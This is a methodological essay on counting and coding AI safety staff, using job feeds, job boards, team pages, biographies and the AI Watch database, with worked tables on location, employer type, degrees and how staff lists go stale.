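AIS Hiring Snapshot has a roster of 13 organizations, but its count does not yet include Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research or Palisade Research. These four advertise on Airtable or Notion pages that have no readable feed, so someone has to enter their roles by hand. GovAI is the only one of the 13 that AIS Hiring Snapshot classes as a governance organization, so the count has none. Because every role comes directly from employers, the count depends on which hiring software they use rather than on a job board's judgement about which roles to list. This probably favours organizations large enough to pay for the software.

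AIS Hiring Snapshot leaves Anthropic's openings out of its count of 69 because most of them aren't safety jobs. It reports that early-career roles make up nearly the same share of Anthropic's openings and takes this as a sign that the shortage of early-career jobs is field-wide. That is weak evidence, because it compares jobs at safety organizations with a list made up largely of sales, engineering and other company jobs. The project has data from only one date so far, so it can't show whether early-career jobs are becoming scarcer.

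### Openings at the AI companies

Denain and Hutcheson's analysis for Epoch AI found the sharp rise in sales-related ("go-to-market") openings mentioned earlier. In its data from early March 2026, these roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%.

These figures can't show that the companies are neglecting safety, because Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for it, and safety jobs could be in research, engineering, policy or security. The number of research openings can also rise while their share falls. For example, OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, of which about 50 were in research. If the total a year earlier had been 350, with 10% in research, research openings would have risen from 35 to about 50.

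The shares also depend on who sorts the jobs. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* puts go-to-market at about 40% of openings at both companies. The newsletter post's author used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to sort openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its go-to-market category includes marketing and partnerships, which may explain some of the difference. The post lists hardware and chip openings only at DeepMind, whereas Epoch's analysis found 21 chip roles at OpenAI.

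The newsletter's safety category combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability fall under research. The category would therefore include someone who protects the company's network but might leave out someone who studies whether models deceive their users.

The same post found only seven research openings across OpenAI's ten named research teams, and none on its alignment team. The author suggested that the teams might be full, OpenAI might be hiring through private channels, or it might have finished the research phase and moved on to products. All three explanations would produce the same careers page but imply very different numbers of safety staff.

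Private hiring is common. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that AI companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for jobs building safety measures into products. Elsewhere in the field, the strongest signal in hiring was having worked directly with a candidate, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Postings therefore miss much of the safety work that Google DeepMind describes as spread across many teams, because engineers who move into it from other departments don't apply through an advertisement.

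### Curated job boards

80,000 Hours runs the best-known curated job board. Its staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organizations, take suggestions from experts and users, and choose the roles they find promising. They usually spend less than a minute on each role if the employer and type of job are familiar. They warn that the board may under-represent new organizations, large ones with too many roles to review, and jobs outside the US and the UK. The board also lists some jobs mainly because they would give people useful experience, so a listing isn't necessarily a safety job.

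An employer's own feed gives every opening at a few organizations, including those for bookkeepers. A curated board gives selected openings at many. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analyzed the board's AI safety and security postings from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026, which came from 540 organizations. She sorted some of them by employer:

| Employer | Postings | Largest single employer, where given |
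|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Anthropic, 253 |
| Nonprofits | 440 | |
| Public institutions | 386 | UK AI Security Institute, 215 |
| Universities | 229 | |
| Not in any of these groups | 1,954 | |

More than half of the postings are in the last row, many of them from small companies, so the table doesn't give reliable shares by employer type. Postings can also far outnumber staff. Anthropic's 253 postings are more than six times McAleese's figure of 40 for its technical safety staff, and the UK institute's 215 are nearly three times his figure of 75. Some postings were for replacements, some may have been repeats, and others were for jobs McAleese wouldn't have counted. Almost half of the AI company postings had an information security tag, compared with 37% for research. Information security staff may well reduce the risk from an AI company's models by keeping hackers out, but few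 counts of safety researchers would include them.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the board listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024. If Zurek's total covers the same kinds of role, subtracting those two years leaves about 125 a month from January 2025 to early March 2026. Hiring has probably grown, but the board's staff had also become better at finding jobs, and their judgement about what to include may have changed. They noticed fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind in the year to March 2025, either because the companies' hiring had changed or because the board's standards had.

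Different definitions may explain some of the apparent contradiction between the 80,000 Hours job board and AIS Hiring Snapshot on seniority. 80,000 Hours found that most postings were for junior or mid-career people, with few for senior or entry-level ones. But it defines junior as one to four years' experience, so the Snapshot's median minimum of four years would count as junior. Zurek identified leadership jobs by words such as "chief", "head" and "director", but not "senior" or "manager", and found 349 of them, or 10%, compared with the Snapshot's 46% for senior titles. The Snapshot covers different employers on a single day, so the words used to classify titles may not explain the whole gap.

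What employers advertise for can also differ from what they struggle to find. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people who run safety organizations, who had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. The board has no skill tag for languages or citizenship, so an analysis of its tags would miss the last two groups.

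A keyword search of the whole labour market gives a very different population. In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) started with 4,457,851 American postings for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023, which the data company Lightcast had collected from websites. Of these, 388,107 matched their keywords for AI ethics and 367,439 matched those for AI governance. Since 114,913 matched both, the total is about 640,000 postings, or 175 times Zurek's. The researchers' starting terms included privacy, compliance and risk management, and the industry with the highest share of matches was finance and insurance. They acknowledge that some of these jobs involve ethics or governance only part of the time. This count measures demand for a set of skills across the economy, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the AI safety field.

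### Announcements of new hires

Unlike a job posting, an announcement that someone has joined an organization records a completed hire. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a "head of preparedness", responsible for preparing for severe risks from its models, with base pay of up to $555,000. Early in February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that he had filled the job. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that the new head came from a safety team at Anthropic. The hire therefore didn't change the number of people working on AI safety.

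Press coverage of such a hire often also gives a career history. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* (2026) used the new head's LinkedIn profile, which listed him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic from May 2025 and, before that, a product manager at Google DeepMind who worked on synthetic data for its Gemini models. The profile title alone wouldn't have identified him as safety staff. If his work at Anthropic was on safety from the start, he entered the field in May 2025, nine months before the announcement.

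Journalists cover few hires. They don't report that a nonprofit has taken on a junior researcher or an operations manager, so a list of announced hires will have too many senior people, people from famous companies and moves between those companies. Announcements also go out of date. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, five months after appointing a new head. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

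Comparing two dated copies of an organization's team page is a better way to find ordinary hires. METR had three openings on 17 June 2026. If its team page gained five names and lost two between that day and December, METR would have hired at least five people and lost at least two, whatever it had advertised. This method misses anyone who joined and left between the two dates, and it works only if the team page lists everyone, which rules out the large AI companies.

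## Assigning location, employer type and education

After collecting names from team pages, profiles and hiring announcements, a compiler has to assign each person a location, an employer type and a level of education to produce composition data. There are several sensible rules for each, and the choice of rule can change the results more than adding or removing a whole organization.

### Location: head office, named office or profile

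The quickest rule for assigning location puts everyone in the country where their employer has its head office. Another uses the office listed for each person on the team page, and a third uses the location people give on their own profiles.

MATS, the training programme, shows how much the answers can differ. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, it runs its fellowships mainly in Berkeley, California, and London. In autumn 2026 its team page had biographies of 71 staff and four board members, but no separate field for location. Thirteen staff biographies place the person in the London or UK office and five in Berkeley or the US. The other 53 don't mention an office. Nobody seems to have counted where MATS staff live according to their profiles, so the last row of this table is invented.

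| Rule | US | UK | Elsewhere | Unknown | UK share of those known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office (Berkeley) | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Office named in the biography | 5 | 13 | 0 | 53 | 72% |
| Place on the profile (invented) | 42 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 32% |

The head-office rule leaves no blanks but omits the London office. Under the team-page rule, 72% of staff with a known office are in Britain, which is almost certainly far too high, since people at a main office have less reason to mention it. If the 53 people without a known office are counted as unknown, the true UK share could be anywhere from 18% to 93%. Two of the 53 biographies contain other clues. One person is a director of the UK subsidiary, and another used to be a manager in the London office. A compiler who accepts such clues needs to record which ones count, or a second person will not get the same table.

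Profiles work best for organizations whose staff work from home. Such an organization may have a legal address in Delaware and no employees there, so the head-office rule can't be used to locate its staff. But a profile shows the location its owner last entered, which may be a city they left two years ago.

The best solution is to record two locations for each person, the country where they work and the country where their employer is headquartered. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, does this for leading AI researchers. A researcher at the American office of Tencent, a Chinese company, has the United States as current country and China as headquarters country. By contrast, *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, reports that 16 of the 20 most prolific organizations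 are "located and/or headquartered" in the US. That phrase leaves unclear how the review counts an American company's laboratory in London.

Grouping countries into regions involves further choices. MacroPolo includes Hong Kong in China, puts Russia in Asia and separates the United Kingdom from Europe. If a compiler keeps the individual countries in the data, other people can regroup them.

### Coding employer type

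Official statisticians have already dealt with many of the hard cases. The OECD manual on research statistics divides research bodies into four sectors, which are business, higher education, government and private nonprofit. The French statistical office's definition, *Institutional research and experimental development sectors*, groups bodies by their economic objectives, main functions and behaviour, and also refers to ownership and economic control. These sectors don't separate start-ups from large AI companies, so a compiler interested in AI safety has to split the business sector. The following rules cover the most common cases.

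| Case | Employer type |
|---|---|
| A company's nonprofit arm | AI company, if the company controls it |
| A university centre funded by grants | University |
| A government institute's contractors | The type of firm that pays them, with the institute as their workplace |
| A training programme's staff | The programme's own legal form, usually nonprofit |
| A training programme's participants | "In training", unless they have a main job elsewhere |
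| An affiliate with several posts | The main employer |
| A researcher with no employer | Independent |

Classifying an employer by who controls it works well for a company's nonprofit arm, but less well when the nonprofit is the parent. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business, so control alone would make every OpenAI researcher a nonprofit employee. An employer's main activity should therefore override who controls it. The European Commission's glossary takes a similar approach, counting nonprofits that produce goods or services for the market as part of the business sector. A nonprofit that earned most of its income by testing models for AI companies would probably be a business under that definition, although most compilers would call it a nonprofit. Either choice is defensible if the compiler states it.

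University centres are simpler to classify because the employer is separate from the funder. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI work at UC Berkeley, whoever funds their project. If the compiler coded them by funder, their employer type could change each time a grant ended.

Counting contractors as government staff can change the government's share of a field substantially. If a field has 200 people, including 60 civil servants and 20 contractors at a government institute, the government's share is 30% without the contractors and 40% with them. If a team page doesn't separate the two groups, the accurate label is "works at a government institute".

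MATS describes itself as an educational research nonprofit, so its staff go in the nonprofit row. But the main programme for its fellows lasts ten weeks, so a compiler who coded them as nonprofit staff would have to recode most of them within months. Many fellows also have another affiliation, such as a doctoral programme.

Affiliates often have more than one employer. GovAI's affiliates include a doctoral student at Oxford who is also research director of a foundation, and one of its adjunct fellows works at RAND, a policy research organization, and is a professor at its graduate school. MacroPolo handled this for authors by using the email address on the paper. Team pages have no equivalent, so the compiler can choose the employer where the person works the most hours or, if the hours are unknown, the first one in the biography. The compiler can also split each person's count equally between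 employers. MacroPolo does something similar when it ranks institutions, giving Tsinghua and Stanford half a paper each if a paper has one author from each.

The OECD's private nonprofit sector is a residual category that covers private individuals as well as nonprofits that don't belong in another sector. Independent safety researchers would therefore count as nonprofit staff. This suits national accounts, but readers interested in job security or supervision will want independent researchers in a separate row.

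Ready-made classifications save work but may not fit the question. *Institution types*, from the open research catalogue OpenAlex, gives every institution exactly one type, taken from the Research Organization Registry. OpenAlex lists the Max Planck Society as a nonprofit and CNRS, the French national research body, as a government agency, although both run research institutes largely on public money. "Company" covers everything from Google to small biotech firms, so Anthropic and a three-person start-up would have the same label.

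### Applying the rules to McAleese's table

Stephen McAleese's 2025 table of technical AI safety organizations has no column for country or employer type, and the results of adding them depend heavily on the rules used. The version on the EA Forum has 67 active rows, including two for Apart Research, at 10 and 40 FTE. Keeping only one of the two leaves 66 organizations, with a total of 584 FTE if the smaller row is kept or 614 if the larger one is.

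In this coding, the large AI companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and every other for-profit company is a start-up. The university row includes professors' research groups, campus centres and Harvard's student team. The nonprofit row includes training programmes and the one researcher listed individually outside a university. It also includes several tiny groups whose legal form isn't obvious, but moving any one of them would change a share by less than a percentage point.

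| Employer type | FTE with Apart at 10 | Share | FTE with Apart at 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 234 | 40% | 264 | 43% |
| Universities | 136 | 23% | 136 | 22% |
| Large AI companies | 90 | 15% | 90 | 15% |
| Start-ups | 73 | 13% | 73 | 12% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 9% | 51 | 8% |
| Total | 584 | 100% | 614 | 100% |

The coding assigns each organization to the country of its head office, and each research group to the country of its university. Google DeepMind counts as British because its own headquarters are in London. Apart and ten smaller groups work remotely, span several countries or have no obvious base, so they share a separate row. "Other countries" consists of 10 FTE each in the Czech Republic, Canada and China, and three in Switzerland.

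| Country | FTE with Apart at 10 | Share | FTE with Apart at 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 362 | 62% | 362 | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 143 | 24% | 143 | 23% |
| Other countries | 33 | 6% | 33 | 5% |
| No clear country | 46 | 8% | 76 | 12% |

The choice of Apart row changes most shares by one point or less, and none by more than about five. Some coding rules matter more. If DeepMind's 30 FTE are counted as American, like its parent company, the British share falls from 24% to 19%. If training programmes and research-support organizations (MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for Safe AI, PIBBSS and Apart) have their own category, the nonprofit share falls from 40% to 29%.

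McAleese's staff numbers matter even more. Replacing his total of 85 for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind with the 373 counted by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson would raise the AI companies' share from 15% to 43%. Her count is broader and later, so it doesn't show that 15% is wrong, but the 15% figure does rely on three of McAleese's guesses.

The British share is equally fragile, because 56% of it comes from two round estimates, 50 FTE at the UK AI Security Institute and 30 at DeepMind. The Chinese share consists of a single research group at Peking University, which reflects McAleese's search rather than the amount of AI safety work in China. These percentages describe only the contents of his table and are not estimates for the field. His non-technical table would give a different split, with 50 FTE at the European AI Office alone.

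### What biographies tell us about education

Biographies rarely give a full record of someone's education, with the level, field, university and year of each degree. Among the 71 MATS staff, only three biographies give dates for a finished period of study. Seven people name a subject they studied and the university but don't mention a degree, and one of them was a Thiel Fellow, which usually means leaving university to start a company. Another 14 give no degree or place of study, although one of them is a university professor and another a physician.

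Unfinished degrees are especially easy to miscode. One MATS biography describes leaving a physics doctorate after four months. Three others mention doctorates in progress, and a fourth mentions PhD research but leaves unclear whether it is complete. MacroPolo records the highest degree that someone has earned or is pursuing, which makes sense for tracing where researchers train. Under that rule, at least 18 of the 71 MATS staff would be coded as having doctorates, instead of the 15 who have clearly finished. A compiler also needs a rule for professional degrees. One person at MATS has a JD, the American law degree, which the figures here don't count as a doctorate.

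A doctorate may also have little to do with AI. The 15 at MATS include doctorates in marine science, nanotechnology and pharmaceutical sciences. A short course may have prepared their holders for AI safety, and at least eight of the 71 biographies mention taking one. LinkedIn profiles have room for courses, but official education statistics don't count them as degrees, and a compiler who records only the highest degree misses them. Self-teaching usually leaves no record. In an online discussion of hiring at AI companies, one OpenAI researcher without an undergraduate degree described learning machine learning alone and publishing papers before joining the company. An empty education section could belong to someone like this or to a professor who never filled it in.

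### Bounds for missing degrees

A compiler can treat the empty education sections like the training-programme alumni without profiles, and calculate the share with doctorates at both extremes. Suppose 30 of 90 records list no degree, and 24 of the other 60 people have doctorates. The share is 27% if none of the 30 has a doctorate and 60% if all of them do.

- If none of the 30 has a doctorate, the share is 24/90, or 27%.
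- If all of them do, it is 54/90, or 60%.
- Among the known records alone, it is 24/60, or 40%.

If a list has n records, of which m don't state a degree and d show a doctorate, the true share of doctorates lies between d/n and (d + m)/n. The width of this range is m/n, so when a third of the records don't state a degree, it is about 33 percentage points, however long the list. The share among records that state a degree, d/(n − m), always falls inside the range, but it equals the true share only if people who omit their degrees have doctorates as often as people who list them.

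The MATS page allows a limited check of that assumption. Of its 71 staff, 28 have the title of research manager or senior research manager, and most of the others work in operations, recruitment, computing or management.

| MATS staff | People | Doctorate | No degree given | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research managers | 28 | 11 | 5 | 39% | 57% | 48% |
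| Everyone else | 43 | 4 | 16 | 9% | 47% | 15% |
| All | 71 | 15 | 21 | 21% | 51% | 30% |

People outside research management are less likely to have a doctorate and twice as likely to give no degree, so the 30% in the bottom row is probably a little high. If the people who give no degree resemble the others in their group, about five of the 21 have doctorates, and the overall share is 28%.

That calculation assumes that research managers who omit their degrees are as likely to have doctorates as those who list them. People with doctorates probably tend to mention them, which would push the true share towards the lower bound. The professor is an exception, and a compiler can resolve such cases by checking university pages. Also assuming that the seven people who "studied" somewhere have no doctorate would lower the upper bound from 51% to 41%.

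Surveys are another source of data on degrees. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 40% of the former fellows who answered its survey had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. A survey avoids the ambiguity of "studied", but the same bounds apply to former fellows who don't reply.

### Hand-coded studies of AI researchers

The closest model for a study of AI safety staff is MacroPolo's work on authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. MacroPolo (2019) used papers from the 2018 conference and separated researchers' country of origin, country of graduate study and current affiliation. For the 2022 conference, it drew a random sample of 186 accepted papers with 867 authors. It then looked up each author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, and recorded their undergraduate and graduate universities, student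 status, current institution, and that institution's type and headquarters country.

MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, which fits a sample of 186 papers. A random sample of 867 individuals would have a margin of about 3 points. The margin for authors is probably between the two, because people who write a paper together often share a university and a country. MacroPolo also coded all 955 authors of the 190 papers chosen for oral presentation and reported no margin of error for them, since coding everyone removes sampling error, though not coding mistakes. The number of accepted papers appears as 2,761 in one place and 2,671 in another. The second fits the reported acceptance rate and is probably right.

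MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of these researchers with undergraduate degrees from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. The method would suit AI safety if it had more institution types. MacroPolo uses only private sector and academia, so staff at METR, a nonprofit, or at the UK AI Security Institute would fit neither.

A list of names also lets later researchers follow the same people. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) starts from the 675 authors in the 2019 sample and follows the 100 who had Chinese undergraduate degrees and were working or studying at American institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Those still at American institutions included 41 company employees, 40 professors and 6 doctoral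 students or postdoctoral researchers. A new sample of authors would not have shown this, because a falling number of Chinese researchers in America can mean either that people left or that fewer arrived.

Missing records may also affect the figures in their article. It reports that 29% of the 2019 authors had Chinese undergraduate degrees and that 56% of those were at American institutions. Applied to 675 people, these percentages give about 110, not 100, and rounding can't explain the difference. MacroPolo may have calculated the percentages only among authors whose degrees it found. Its methodology doesn't mention missing degrees, so readers can't calculate bounds on the percentages.

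Public atlases built from researchers' homepages cover more people with less checking. LLMpeople profiles researchers who worked on language models at companies including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and places each company in one head-office city. Its *Harvard University* group, for researchers who studied there, contains only four people, which reflects the atlas's coverage rather than Harvard's role in AI. The employer labels are also unreliable. One person is labelled Google but works at Anthropic according to their biography, another is labelled NVIDIA but leads a team at ByteDance, and a third's current employer is unclear. The labels seem to come from technical reports that these people helped write, perhaps for a former employer.

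Compilers of safety data could copy some of the atlas's features. Each LLMpeople record can include a completeness score, the number of public sources, the date of the last review and a link for suggesting corrections. One record was listed as 43% complete, with two public sources and a last review on 12 March 2026.

### Codings of safety staff and fellows

Nobody seems to have published a study like MacroPolo's for AI safety staff or for the leaders of safety organizations. The largest related effort, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers more than 600 alumni of fellowships such as MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Its author used AI tools to extract data from profiles and personal judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, and called the results directional. The data include only alumni who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and the author thought people were less likely to list less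 competitive programmes. About a fifth of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship in the field, so adding up separate tables for each fellowship would count many people more than once. Those people may also have a different mix of degrees from the rest.

There is less evidence on safety researchers' degrees. *How to become an AI safety researcher* reports interviews with eleven researchers. Three had dropped out of doctoral programmes, and almost all the others had a doctorate or were working towards one. A commenter who doubted that this was typical checked organizations' websites and staff's LinkedIn profiles, and found that one in eight research staff at Redwood Research, five of eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half at the Alignment Research Center had started a doctorate.

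The interviews show how easily a small, selected group can mislead. The commenter's check is the kind of coding that the field lacks, but "started a doctorate" includes people who left before finishing, so these figures aren't comparable with the 21–51% for completed doctorates at MATS. They also cover only research staff. Redwood's figure left out recent hires, and at an organization with eight researchers, one new hire can change the share by about ten points.

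### Degree country, workplace and nationality

Sheehan and Zhuang call the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree a rough proxy for country of origin. It is often the only clue in public data, because people rarely state their nationality on a profile or team page. MacroPolo codes origin this way, but its summary describes 42% of the 2022 researchers as "foreign nationals" working in a different country, which the data can't show. An Indian citizen who took an undergraduate degree in America and stayed would count as an American working at home, and an American who took one in Canada and then returned would count as a Canadian abroad.

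Inferring nationality from undergraduate degrees wrongly counts foreign students as citizens and misses citizens who studied abroad, and these errors need not cancel. Suppose 50 safety researchers have undergraduate degrees from universities in one country, 15 of them former international students, and another five citizens of that country took their degrees abroad. A count by degree gives 50 and a count by nationality gives 40. Counting by degree will tend to overstate how many researchers come from countries whose universities attract many foreign students, such as the United Kingdom.

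Which details to record about a researcher depends on the question. A hypothetical researcher might have an Iranian passport, an undergraduate degree from Toronto, a doctorate from Stanford and a job in London at Google DeepMind. A study of visa rules needs her nationality, which her profile probably omits. An estimate of Britain's share of safety research needs her workplace, and a study of which universities train safety researchers needs both degrees. A single "country" column could list her as Iranian, Canadian, American or British, and readers could not tell which rule the compiler had used.

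## How the records go out of date

A correct record of someone's country, employer type and degrees becomes wrong when that person changes jobs and nobody updates the record. AI Watch, the database of people and organizations mentioned earlier, is the best place to watch this staleness build up. Issa Rice began work on it on 23 October 2017 and publishes the data files and code, so anyone can check where a record came from and roughly how old it is.

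### One record

Each row in the database describes one position. A copy of the files on uithub, a website that shows code projects as plain text, includes this row for a co-founder of the company Encultured AI:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Andrew Critch |
| Organization | Encultured AI |
| Title | CEO & Co-founder |
| Start date | 1 December 2021, precise to the month |
| End date | blank |
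| Sources | the company's website, archived on 31 March 2022, and a LinkedIn profile |
| Relation to AI safety | blank |
| Subject | blank |
| Employment type | part-time |
| Cause area | AI safety |

The database accepts only complete dates, so contributors who know only the month enter its first day and record separately that the day is unknown. One row lists Critch in a part-time position, and a second lists him as full-time chief executive from March 2022. The part-time position must have ended then, but its end date is still blank, so a program that counts positions without end dates would count him twice.

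The field for relation to AI safety has four possible values. "Position" means that the job itself, or the whole organization, is about safety. "AGI organization" is for jobs at companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and have voiced concerns about safety. "GCR organization" is for jobs at bodies that study global catastrophic risks. Outsiders can't be sure that jobs in these last two categories involve safety. Contributors use "unrelated" for jobs outside AI safety, so they can follow people who move in or out of it.

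### Who is in the database

AI Watch has no firm criteria for inclusion, but Rice describes some working rules. People qualify by publishing new work on AI safety, such as a paper, a blog post or even a substantial comment on someone else's post. Rice includes office managers at safety organizations and leaves out funders. At companies building AGI and institutes that study catastrophic risks, Rice tries to add only the people who work on safety, but adds everyone if it isn't possible to tell who works on it.

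Adding everyone can bring in people with no connection to the field. The files label eight positions at Theiss Research as AI safety, and one of them belonged to a physicist who worked on imaging for aviation security. Rice also acknowledges gaps, mainly among independent researchers, former staff and interns. Most organizations leave interns off their team pages, so contributors would have to find them one by one.

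Rice's *AI Watch* gives a total of 9,061 positions on its front page, which seems to be far more than the number in AI safety. The same page lists names for 155 organizations, with only about 2,060 entries in all. Some people have held several jobs at one organization, but there would need to be more than four jobs per entry on average to account for the difference.

The total almost certainly includes Org Watch, a sister site for positions outside AI safety, which Rice began in June 2018. Both sites use the same database, according to the guide for AI Watch contributors, and the files include staff at animal charities, a longevity foundation and an alliance concerned with volcanoes. AI Watch's maintainer describes Org Watch's criteria for inclusion as "completely arbitrary".

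This changes the meaning of the figures for missing data. Of the 9,061 positions, 1,109 (12%) have no start date, 6,172 (68%) have no end date and 8,149 (90%) have no stated relation to AI safety. Many of the 90% are presumably at charities to which that data field doesn't apply. But the field is also blank for Encultured AI and the Harvard AI Safety Team, and the file for Palisade Research omits it. To get these percentages for AI safety alone, a reader could download the public-domain files and keep only the rows with AI safety as their cause area.

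The website also lags behind the files it draws on, because it gets new data only when somebody runs a program on its server. In January 2026 the front page still listed its last update as 16 June 2024. Contributors had reviewed some records as recently as August 2025, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code projects, shows changes to the files on 30 January 2026. Funding is part of the problem. Rice explains that the current funder pays mostly for updating the records of existing organizations and adding some new ones, and hardly at all for improving the site.

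### Recovering old team pages

Most organizations remove people from their team pages without announcing it. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages, and contributors to AI Watch use them to work out who worked where and when. They compare the names on successive copies of a team page. If the page has moved, they find the earlier page through the link on an old copy of the organization's homepage. Old biographies can also help, and Rice wrote a program that extracts joining dates from an archived staff page of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

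Contributors to the files dated staff changes at Wild-Animal Suffering Research, a small research group, using copies of its team page from 20 July and 28 September 2017. They recorded 28 September as both the start date of a new researcher and the end date of an external reviewer. Both changes could have happened at any time in the ten weeks between the copies, but the files mark both dates as precise to the month.

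Start dates taken from archived pages often show when somebody first appeared online rather than when they started the job. All five people at the Future of Life Foundation have a start date of 18 October 2023, the date of the archived page that contributors cite for them. If a group forms in 2021 but the Wayback Machine first copies its page in 2023, a count of new jobs by year could put the whole group in 2023.

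Some pages have no archived copies. For Condor Camp, a training programme, contributors noted that they found none, and relied on LinkedIn profiles.

### What a blank end date means

A blank end date can mean that the person still holds the position or that nobody recorded their departure. If every blank meant the person was still in the position, the people in the database would hold 6,172 positions today.

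Four of the seven positions recorded at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, have the title "SERI MATS scholar (2023)". On 17 March 2024, well after a ten-week MATS programme would have ended, contributors reviewed these records and marked them as current because the team page still listed the scholars. The scholars may have stayed on after the programme, or the page may have been out of date.

Rice's yearly counts of positions that started and ended give an idea of how many departures are missing. Subtracting all earlier ends from all earlier starts gives the number of positions recorded as ongoing at the beginning of a year, excluding those with no start date.

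| Year | Open on 1 January | Ended during the year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,135 | 388 | 18% |
| 2019 | 2,588 | 316 | 12% |
| 2020 | 3,144 | 308 | 10% |
| 2021 | 3,712 | 310 | 8% |
| 2022 | 4,333 | 315 | 7% |
| 2023 | 4,735 | 210 | 4% |

The decline in these shares is much more likely to come from contributors recording a falling share of departures than from people staying longer. If the shares were accurate, people would have been a quarter as likely to leave in 2023 as in 2018, and a typical position would last more than 20 years. Each missed departure also stays in the "open" column for every later year, which lowers the share further. The 18% for 2018 may be closer to the truth, but it includes people who changed title without leaving.

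Counts of new positions have the same problem in the most recent years. The database lists 931 positions that started in 2021, 717 in 2022, 534 in 2023 and 32 in 2024. Some of the fall may be real, but 32 in five and a half months is about an eighth of the 2023 pace. Rice warns that, with so many dates missing, the yearly table will be useful only in the future.

### Everyone who was ever there

The front page groups people by organization but doesn't separate past from present, so former staff stay on the lists unless they successfully ask for removal. Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, appears under two institutes. The OpenAI list has 363 names, including Elon Musk, a co-founder who left its board in 2018, and nine people who are also listed under Anthropic. A tenth, Chris Olah, is on both lists under different names, as "Christopher Olah" at OpenAI and "Chris Olah" at Anthropic.

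The figure of 363 is therefore a poor guide to OpenAI today. It is much smaller than the company's total headcount, and much larger than the 15 technical safety researchers in Stephen McAleese's 2025 table or the 200 safety staff that Mentat reported.

The list for the Center for Human-Compatible AI has 122 names, while one of the center's researchers estimated that it had about 18 technical staff. Departures explain only part of the difference. The list also includes professors at other universities, such as Joseph Halpern and Bart Selman of Cornell, and appears to count one person twice, as "Beth Barnes" and "Elizabeth Barnes".

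The front page still lists 29 names under Ought, although most of its staff have moved to Elicit. Nine of the ten people the files list at Elicit are among those 29. Elicit isn't on the front page, probably because its rows have no cause area. Anyone who used the page as a list of current staff would wrongly place those nine people at Ought.

### How fast a list goes out of date

Suppose someone makes a complete list of N people on one day and never updates it. People leave at a rate of t per year, the field grows at a rate of g per year, and the list is a years old. Both rates are continuous, so t = 0.15 means about 14% of any group leave within a year.

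1. After a years, N × e^(−ta) of the people on the list are still there. The share who have left is 1 − e^(−ta).
2. Meanwhile the field has grown to N × e^(ga) people.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of present staff who are on the list, e^(−(t+g)a). The share missing from it is 1 − e^(−(t+g)a).

The faster the field grows, the larger the share of its people who are missing from an old list, but growth doesn't make the names on that list any less accurate.

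This calculation uses g = 0.19 for AI safety, which corresponds to the 21% annual growth in McAleese's curve for technical staff. The leaving rate of 0.15 is an assumption.

| Age of the list | Listed people who have left | Present staff missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 16% |
| 1 year | 14% | 29% |
| 18 months | 20% | 40% |
| 2 years | 26% | 49% |
| 3 years | 36% | 64% |

After 18 months, a list of 100 people would have 80 correct names and 20 wrong ones, and the field would have grown to 133 people. The list would be missing 53 of them, although its total would be only 25% too low.

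The results depend on the growth rate and the leaving rate. McAleese's two direct counts imply growth of about 30% a year, which would raise the share of present staff missing from the list after 18 months from 40% to 46%. With the original growth rate and a leaving rate of 0.25, 48% of present staff would be missing after 18 months, and 31% of the listed people would have left.

Individual organizations can differ from the average by much more. Anthropic's headcount grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, a continuous rate of about 0.98 per year, so a complete staff list from 18 months ago would lack about 82% of its present employees. A list of the same age for a group that isn't growing would lack only 20%.

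Even if AI Watch's front page had been complete on 16 June 2024, by October 2026 about 29% of the people it listed as current staff would have left, and 54% of the people now in the field would be missing from the page.

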